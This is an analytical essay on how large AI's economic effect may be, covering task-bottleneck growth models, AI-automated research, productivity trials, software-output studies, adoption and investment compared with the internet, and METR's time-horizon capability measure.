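The table assumes that people whose jobs are taken by AI do no other work. That is the right way to isolate the effect of free tasks, but it is unrealistic. If half the workers lose their tasks to machines and all of them move to the other half of the work, each remaining task gets twice as many people.

Moving the workers multiplies output by another 1/(1 − *s*), provided that people did all the work before and everyone is equally good at everything. At σ = 0.5, making half the tasks free then raises output fourfold instead of twofold, and making 95% of them free raises it 400-fold instead of 20-fold. Moving workers also matters when tasks can't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0). Freeing a fifth of the economy's labor then adds nothing to output unless the workers move, in which case output rises by 25%, the ceiling in the earlier example based on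 Eli Dourado's argument about slow sectors.

In a real economy the effect is smaller, because production also depends on machines and buildings, which don't increase when workers move. In Jones and Tonetti's example of remote work, half of all labor becomes free to move. If those workers doubled the labor on the remaining human tasks, and were as good at them as the people already there, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The gain would go from slightly above internet-sized to more than three times the top of the range.

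How many people would move depends partly on how much time they have. Unlike the simple formula, *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) limits the hours worked on tasks that need a certain skill to what the people who have that skill can supply. For example, an accountant who loses their job can't start work as an electrician the next week. The table's numbers are therefore probably closer to the truth for the first few years after a sudden wave of automation. The gains from moving arrive as people retrain or as younger people choose different jobs.

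### A ceiling can be very high

The argument that people will always have to do something shows only that AI's effect has a limit, though it is often taken to mean that the effect will be modest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work is the ultimate bottleneck, and that even if AI did 99% of the execution, the last 1% of human oversight would prevent a singularity. If that 1% is also 1% of costs, the formula gives an economy 100 times as large at σ = 0.5 and about seven times as large at σ = 0.3, before anybody moves to a new job. A sevenfold rise takes about a century at 2% growth. If it happened in twenty years, growth would average about 10% a year, which is well short of explosive growth but faster than the United States has ever grown over a period that long.

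What happens after that depends on whether AI eventually automates every human task. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed in a 2019 model that bottlenecks may hold growth back, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti work through both cases and one in between.

If 5% of tasks always need a person, automating the other 95% makes the economy several times larger, and then growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the 5%. Candidates for such tasks include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and playing professional sports. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth can either explode or stay finite, depending on the details. *Bridging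 Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another recent model in which a growth singularity is possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. So a task that will always need people rules out explosive growth only if its share of the work stops shrinking.

Full automation removes the shortage of workers because machines can build more machines, but it doesn't make growth explosive by itself. With Jones and Tonetti's starting values, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, so $100 of machines produces $40 a year. A fifth of that, $8, goes into new machines, and $5 of the old ones wear out, so the stock grows at an ordinary 3% a year. If machines were four times as productive for the same money, $100 of them would produce $160 a year, of which $32 would go into new machines, and growth would be 27%. Explosive growth therefore needs machines that do all the work and produce output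 worth their own price within months.

Objections about physical limits are strongest here. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create land or natural resources, and factories need both. A fourfold improvement in what a dollar of machinery produces may be achievable, since computing has improved by far more, but it would have to extend beyond computers to mines, power stations and construction equipment. Someone who expects 30% growth from AI should be able to explain how those would become so productive.

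*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* sets out what a permanent physical limit would require. (Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people, like picking up a cup, are hard for machines.) The paper defines a task as a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of the task done, or the value of doing slightly more of it, also grows without limit. If computing power stays finite, people can keep physical jobs because automating them costs too much. If computing power grows without limit, people are sure to keep such jobs only if no amount of money could automate at least one essential physical task, which is a much stronger claim than that robots currently do some physical tasks badly.

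Like slow diffusion, bottlenecks do little to protect against misuse, because an attacker needs to break only one link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, and perhaps at little else, to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

### AI that produces ideas

In most growth models, long-run growth comes from new ideas, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Doubling the number of workers and factories doubles output, and doubling the stock of knowledge as well more than doubles it. Rich countries haven't been able to keep doubling all three because higher output doesn't produce more workers. If AI could replace people at work, higher output would pay for more AI workers, some of which would produce more ideas, and growth would speed up.

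Anton Korinek and Philip Trammell, Tom Davidson, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have explored versions of this argument, and Jones and Tonetti cite them among those who highlight the possibility of explosive growth. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labor, though they didn't think anyone could be highly confident of it. GATE, a model Epoch AI published in 2025, adds investment to the argument. Investors buy chips, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips.

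All of these models have to deal with the fact that ideas get harder to find. A standard way to write this is:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort^λ ÷ (stock of ideas)^(1 − φ)

Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from earlier research on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate is then proportional to research effort divided by the cube of the stock of ideas. To keep the stock growing at 1% a year, research effort has to grow by about 3% a year. When humans do the research, effort eventually can't grow faster than the population and the share of people who do research.

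AI researchers can find ideas that make it possible to run more AI researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the return to research, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines as the number of times the result doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that the result is the number of AI researchers those chips can run, and that the first doubling of cumulative effort takes a year. If the return is 2, the next doubling of effort takes six months and the one after that three months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into two years. If the return is 1, every doubling takes a year. If it is 0.5, the next three take about 1.4, 2 and 2.8 years, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

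The infinite number of doublings comes from assuming that the return stays at 2 forever. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the return has to fall below 1 at some point. A forecaster needs to know how many doublings happen before then. At a return of 2, five doublings would make the AI research workforce up to about a thousand times larger, but thirty would be absurd.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes running more AI researchers on the same chips from making each one more capable. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. Without those gains the number stays fixed, and in this kind of model a fixed population can't sustain exponential growth, however much it learns. Each kind of progress has its own return, and if the lower of the two stays below 1, growth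 eventually slows. The calculation also requires full automation, because if people still have to do some essential part of the research, they eventually limit its pace. Davidson's 2026 work on automating AI research likewise isolates what Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, calls "demanding conditions" for explosive growth.

### Enough researchers, too few experiments

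*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, makes the best-known case that AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows less than 5% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of a given ability was improving about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, so a year after it matched all human research effort, it would be 25 times as large.

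With Jones and Tonetti's parameters, raising growth in ideas from 1% to 10% takes a single tenfold jump in effort, followed by growth in effort of about 30% a year to offset ideas getting harder to find. On paper, an AI workforce growing 25-fold a year would far exceed this, making the tenfold jump in under nine months. Even much slower growth would be more than enough.

But this treats effort as the only thing research needs. Even with a thousand times as many researchers, cancer research would still need patients, and AI research would still need chips for experiments. Forethought's essay acknowledges that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than particle physics or drug development. It also projects that the trends will slow, allowing for training runs another 10,000 times larger and algorithms another 1,000 times more efficient. Together, these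 amount to a fivefold improvement each year for a decade, about half the recent rate.

The bottleneck formula applies to a single AI company as well as to a whole economy. Suppose that computing power makes up half of a company's research costs and that σ between computing power and researchers is 0.5. Unlimited free AI researchers would then only double the pace of progress with the same chips. At σ = 0.75 they would make it eight times as fast, still short of the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. If σ were above 1, the speedup would have no upper limit.

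Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In their baseline model, computing power and researchers were substitutes, which would allow a rapid takeoff in software alone. Their second model accounted for the possibility that useful experiments have to be about as large as the best current AI models, so that the same chips can run fewer and fewer of them. In that model, computing power and researchers were complements. Whether software progress has no ceiling or a low one therefore depends on how large experiments have to be, and the data from these four companies were not enough to determine that.

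The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose them more carefully and learn more from small ones. That could raise the ceiling a good deal. The reply would be more convincing with an estimate of how much current progress depends on large experiments, since choosing experiments better can't replace a run that has to be large to be informative.

### What happens when the pieces are put together

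Jones and Tonetti combine bottlenecks with automated research in a single model and fit it to American history. They estimate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. In their account, most of the growth came from giving improving machines more tasks, yet the overall growth rate did not rise.

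They then run the model forward twice. In the first run, AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate, an internet-sized gain spread over forty years instead of about ten. In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

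The second run already looks wrong in one respect, because US output per person isn't growing at 4.2%. Jones and Tonetti treat the two runs as extremes and expect something in between.

In the slower run, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything. If AI continues the historical pattern, therefore, decades of growth statistics wouldn't show whether explosive growth was coming.

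Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divergence largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), attributes much of it to timing instead. He found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. The fastest scenario in the version he discusses reached 13% in that year, compared with just under 10% in the March 2026 draft. Fitting the model to history more carefully can't settle his objection, because he expects AI to break with that history.

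The historical data are less reliable than the precise results suggest. No official statistics record what fraction of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". Their estimates imply that, across the private sector, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. When they halve the automation rate as a check, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

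The forecast is even more sensitive. The model's long-run behavior depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It combines the returns to research with the effect of automation. If Φ is below 1 and population grows by 1% a year, growth in income per person eventually settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) percent a year. That is 4% when Φ is 0.8 and 9% when it is 0.9. When Φ reaches 1, growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti's historical pattern gives a Φ of 0.95 and long-run growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes more than a century to get there. With half the automation rate, their approximate formula gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of about 1.3% a year, slower than today's.

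## AI at work: trials, adoption, revenue and productivity figures

The task formula requires an estimate of how much AI helps with a task, which economists usually take from studies of people at work. The most reliable studies are randomized trials, in which researchers assign access to AI at random. Without randomization, the most eager or capable workers may adopt AI first, and they might have done better than their colleagues anyway.

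### What the trials found

In an influential early study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed a company's customer-support agents as it introduced an AI assistant in stages. The study, which wasn't a randomized trial, had data on 5,179 agents, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), and found that the assistant did little for the most skilled. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average productivity gain at 14–15% and the gain for novices at 34%. Novices likely gained more because the assistant taught them what the best agents already did. The assistant was a first-generation tool, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

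*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random group of its developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Among the 4,867 developers in the trials, those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 6% to 46%.

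METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

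These results are compatible, because an assistant helps people less when they already know the code well. The developers' mistake about their own speed may matter more than the slowdown, since it casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by the ten returning developers by 18% (range 38% less to 9% more) and by the 47 new developers by 4% (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.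 The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR calls it very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

Few studies have measured AI's effect on productivity, even in programming, where AI has been studied most. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 such studies in programming, 10 of them randomized. Nine measured how long a task took, four counted commits (saved batches of changes to code) and one counted lines of code, but none measured the value of the software.

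### Why saved time gives neither a size nor a date

Suppose customer-support agents make up 2% of all workers and AI makes each of them 15% more productive. The economy would get a one-time gain of 0.3%. To reach the 3–14% range for an internet-sized technology, the same 15% gain would have to spread to between a fifth of all workers and nearly all of them. The trial measures the 15%, but the size of the overall effect depends just as much on how many workers get that gain. When the full effect arrives depends on how long the gain takes to spread, which can't be learned from a few months at one company.

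People may also spend the time they save on work that matters less. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but without AI the researcher might never have built it.

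Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the developers in the first trial were, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. About 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

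AI can also speed up work without changing the result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI shortened chats and raised customers' ratings. But customers were just as likely to get in touch again within three days, which suggests the agents weren't solving more of their problems.

### From code to finished software

Software is the best place to see what happens to a large gain on one task, because developers leave records of almost every step. They write code, save it in commits, bundle the commits into pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product), and eventually release a new version.

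In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their number of approved pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools with no per-person limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests slightly more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

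Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. About 12 points of this came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods are too strict, because they treat the company's surge in early 2026 as a general trend. Still, the estimates differ about threefold depending on the method, even with unusually good data.

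The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have inflated their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewing came under strain, with 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, so quality doesn't seem to have collapsed. Data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers are less reassuring. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than the developers' gains.

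Ten months is very fast compared with the decades that factory owners took to reorganize around electric motors. This supports the view that companies can adapt to AI quickly, but this one made software and had enthusiastic managers and an open budget, and He and colleagues consider its gains closer to an upper limit than an average. AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so a bank with thirty-year-old systems would probably gain less. Spending also grew faster than output. Monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

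A pull request is several steps away from software a customer can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Their estimates cover three generations of tools together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

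| What they counted | Output as a multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI often writes long-winded code, so the first row exaggerates the gain. Commits and releases are harder to inflate this way, and the gain still shrinks from 180% for commits to 30% for releases.

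Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the bottleneck model, applied to each stage of making software. A stage needs the output of the stage before it and some human work, and neither is a good substitute for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. If we measure everything relative to its level before AI, their estimates give:

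output of a stage = (0.75 × input⁻³ + 0.25 × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code were unlimited and free and the amount of human work stayed the same, the formula's first term would disappear, and the next stage would produce at most 1.59 times as much as before. Applying the formula at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases reduces the gain to about 9%. Autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, raised releases by about 10%.

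Agents that work alongside the developer have already exceeded these limits. They raised the number of files changed by 187%, although effortless coding alone should have added no more than 59%, and they raised releases by 20%. They must therefore also be doing some of the work at later stages. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized, but it shows how the same data can support opposite expectations. Human work currently limits the gain greatly, but each new kind of tool has taken over some of that work.

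Developers are releasing more software, but its use has not yet risen to match. They added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and were adding about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New apps did not collect more ratings in their first three months, and downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. Many of the extra apps have hardly any users. This may reflect the phone app market more than AI, because people have limited time for apps and already have plenty. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, which can be worth writing even for twenty users.

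Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer wants companies to make teams smaller and move people to the stages where work piles up. Factory owners had to learn something similar about electric motors, although moving developers is much cheaper than putting up a new building.

### AI and the internet at the same age

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a survey that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, when ChatGPT was less than two years old. They put internet use at about 20% two years after 1995, so by their count AI spread twice as fast.

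AI's lead over the internet in adoption depends on the starting years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, seven years before the survey. Seven years after the web opened to the public in 1991, about 40% of American adults were online, according to Pew. AI and the internet are level if we count each from its invention, but AI is well ahead if we count from the first product that ordinary people wanted. The second count is better for predicting how soon people will take up the next AI product, though part of AI's lead comes from the internet, since people could try ChatGPT without buying a computer or a modem.

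The worldwide figures look even more favorable to AI. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after its launch. That is about a tenth of the world's population, a share the internet reached around 2002, eleven years after the web opened to the public.

A count of users gives someone who asks for a recipe once a week the same weight as someone who works with AI all day. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey, about a quarter of workers used AI for work in a given week but only about one in ten used it every workday, which is why AI's share of work hours was so small despite its many users. Surveys in the 1990s mostly asked whether people went online at all, so we can't easily adjust the internet figures for how much people used it. The 2024 figures are also a poor guide to software development now. In one survey, over 70% of developers reported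 using AI daily in 2026, and at one company, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end of the period studied.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI than individuals, at least in the US Census Bureau's survey. The share that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in the fall of 2023 to just under 10% in August 2025. The bureau later widened the question to cover any business function, so its higher figures since then aren't comparable with these. Under either wording, a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

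METR's survey also asked a question roughly like the one in earlier experiments on how much people would need to be paid to give up search engines or email. The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. For someone earning $60,000 a year, that would be about $17,400 a year, almost exactly what the median American wanted in 2017 for giving up search engines. The match is a coincidence, and the comparison is weak because METR surveyed technical workers rather than ordinary Americans, both questions were hypothetical, and METR used an AI model to estimate the salaries.

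### Investment and the revenue it needs

The AI investment boom is 60% larger than the dot-com bubble was at its peak, according to calculations by Joachim Klement, a strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, reported in *BofA says you'll be 10x more productive with AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Klement also attributes 93% of US GDP growth to technology investment, compared with 56% at the height of the earlier boom in technology, media and telecoms. The GDP comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the share goes up whenever the rest of the economy grows slowly. Much of the equipment is also imported, and imports don't count toward GDP.

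The internet investment boom peaked in 2000, five years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic. AI investment passed that peak less than four years after ChatGPT's release. But if we count the internet from 1991 and AI from 2017, both took about nine years to reach that level. The two booms also started from different levels of investment. Bank of America Institute (2026) puts total US investment other than housing at 17.7% of GDP, and notes that earlier cycles that started lower had more room for mistakes. That total includes factories and offices unrelated to AI.

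The amount investors spend on AI shows how large an effect they hope it will have. Klement uses a projection that five big technology companies will spend $658 billion in 2026 and increase their spending by 20% a year until 2030, for a total of about $4.9 trillion over five years. He calculates that to earn a 10% return, they would need $2 trillion to $5 trillion in extra revenue a year with hardly any extra costs, which would mean quadrupling their current revenue.

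World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the five companies would need about 2% to 4% of it. If AI raises world output by 8%, the middle of the range for an internet-sized technology, the gain would be $9.6 trillion a year, and the companies would have to collect between a fifth and half of it. If AI raised output by only 3%, the upper revenue figure would exceed the entire gain. Companies that sell a new technology rarely keep that much of its value, because competition passes most of it on to customers. So Klement could be right that the investments will disappoint even if AI is as big as the internet.

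### Productivity and jobs in the national figures

Goldman Sachs reported in March 2026 "no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level". The bank also found a median productivity gain of 30% in customer support and software, where firms use AI most, according to *'Nobody knows anything' and 'this time is different'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Both findings can easily be true. Suppose customer support and software make up 4% of the economy's work, and a third of that work has become 30% more productive over three years. Output would be 0.4% higher, or just over 0.1 percentage points a year. Productivity growth often changes by a full point or more from one year to the next for unrelated reasons. In 2007, after the productivity boom, Oliner and colleagues still couldn't estimate the trend to within a point in either direction. An effect of 0.1 points would be undetectable,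 and even the 0.8 points of an internet-sized technology could take several years to confirm.

The employment studies disagree more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations with official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average changes of more than one or two percent. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. If those reports are accurate, very little of the time saved turned into higher pay.

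Using US payroll records, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported in August 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Employers may have stopped hiring beginners because AI does beginners' work, but technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. The researchers tried to separate these causes by comparing workers within the same firm.

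Neither study helps much in estimating AI's eventual economic impact. A country can lose jobs in a few occupations without producing more, and it can become much richer while total employment stays the same, as happened with electricity.

### Bank of America's two numbers

A Bank of America report from May 2026 claimed that AI is more powerful than electricity or the internet, according to one of Lichtenberg's articles, or bigger than the two combined, according to the other. Even the stronger claim wouldn't require a 9 on Silver's logarithmic scale, because two technologies at exactly 8.0 add up to 8.3. Yet the bank estimated that AI currently adds 0.1% a year to productivity, in a world economy growing by 3.5%.

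The "current" effect of 0.1% seems to be an old ten-year forecast divided by ten. It was not measured in productivity statistics. By Lichtenberg's account, the bank used the same task shares and cost savings as Acemoglu and got the same 0.66%. Lichtenberg says this is a theoretical ceiling that friction inside companies reduces to 0.1% a year. A simpler explanation is that Acemoglu's figure covers ten years, so it comes to 0.07% a year, which rounds to 0.1%.

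The bank also thinks the gain could become ten times as large over the next decade, citing a 2024 estimate by Aghion and his co-author of 0.7 points a year, which is ten times Acemoglu's. Cheaper models would make more tasks worth automating, and the cost of running AI has been halving about every three months. The bank calculates that automating every task AI can already transform would multiply the gain by more than seven. But it already counts 23% of those tasks as worth automating, so the basic formula gives a multiple of only 4.3 (100% divided by 23%). The bank must be assuming something more, perhaps larger savings on each task.

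A tenfold increase would add about one percentage point to annual growth. Over ten years, that makes output about 10% higher, an internet-sized gain. The bank describes AI as a much bigger change than its own figures imply, but two of its arguments could explain the difference. It expects a J-curve, with large benefits arriving after a slow start, and it argues that AI can speed up invention in a way that electricity and the internet couldn't. The second argument, if correct, would justify the bank's description, but the 10% estimate doesn't include the effect of faster invention.

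The economist Tyler Cowen's forecast is close to the bank's on this measure, though he sounds far more cautious. He expects AI to raise annual US growth only from 2% to 2.5%, because 40% to 50% of the economy is in sectors such as government, health care and higher education that will be very slow to change. An extra half point a year makes output 5% higher after ten years, which is also similar to the internet's effect. Cowen considers this transformative because it could keep the US national debt under control, but it is much smaller than the effect of an industrial revolution.

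### What rapid adoption and a small effect can show

ChatGPT turns four in November 2026. When the web was four years old, in 1995, the productivity boom was just starting and did not yet appear in the official figures. So AI's small effect on national productivity so far is about what we should expect from a technology that ends up as big as the internet.

A small economic effect so far is also about what we should expect if AI will be much bigger than the internet. In both the AI 2027 scenario and the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two runs, the wider economy hardly changes at first. Suppose someone started out giving the two outcomes equal chances, and thinks a small effect by 2026 was 95% likely if AI will be internet-sized and 80% likely if it will be much bigger. They should now give the bigger outcome a 46% chance. The small effect is much stronger evidence against the view that the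 AI of 2023 would transform the economy by now.

Fast adoption doesn't show how large AI's effect will be either. Social media spread very quickly, and Silver gives it only a high 7. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists could reasonably say that too few firms had computers or internet access for the benefits to show up in productivity figures. That explanation is less convincing for AI, because most people who want a chatbot already have one. If AI's measured effect is still tiny in the early 2030s, the remaining explanations will be that firms are slow to reorganize, that people are still the bottleneck, or that AI isn't as useful as its users think.

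## Capability trends and AI that does AI research

The main reason people give for expecting AI to have a larger effect than the internet is that AI might design its own successor. The internet helped engineers share their work, but it didn't do that. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compares such an AI to a 3D printer that could print itself a better print head with no outside technology. He says no technology of this class has ever existed, and he thinks one could within two years.

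*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, allows that AGI may matter no more than the internet or smartphones. But it also says that if AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could grow hyperbolically, with each doubling taking less time than the last. A shrinking doubling time would therefore be a sign that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

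### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, "length" means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer can score. It pays professionals to do most of them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

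chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

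| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Late 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (range 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The figures up to Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR updated its tasks and results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The GPT-6 Astra figure and the doubling time of 3.6 months come from that update, but are cited here from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which took them from the news site The Information.

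The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months. It then grew about sixtyfold in the 21 months from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, doubling about every three and a half months. But nearly all of that speedup had happened by GPT-5, since the horizon doubled every three and a half to four months between o1 and GPT-5. Progress sped up when companies began training "reasoning" models in 2024, and AI agents couldn't do much research then. The data show faster exponential growth, but no clear sign that the doubling time has kept shrinking.

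The doubling time hasn't lengthened either. It is 3.6 months, which still means tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about that rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The gains had come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and gets rewarded for success, and the post's author thought they would shrink once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on it.

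### Why long horizons are hard to read

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it can do. The tasks behind the original series mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so the data contained little evidence of where its abilities ended, and the upper end of the range for its horizon is 13 times the lower end. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks are unreliable.

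Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people each do 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. In its November update, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. The new tasks can measure more capable models, but they make the time horizon depend more on METR's estimates.

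Critics also object to the short tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR accepts much of the first point. Its tasks come with clear instructions and involve no colleagues, and the people it times know nothing about the project beforehand. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a new hire two hours, and perhaps takes someone who knows the code much less.

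### A broader index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks into a single number. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is 17% faster, though the two periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ.

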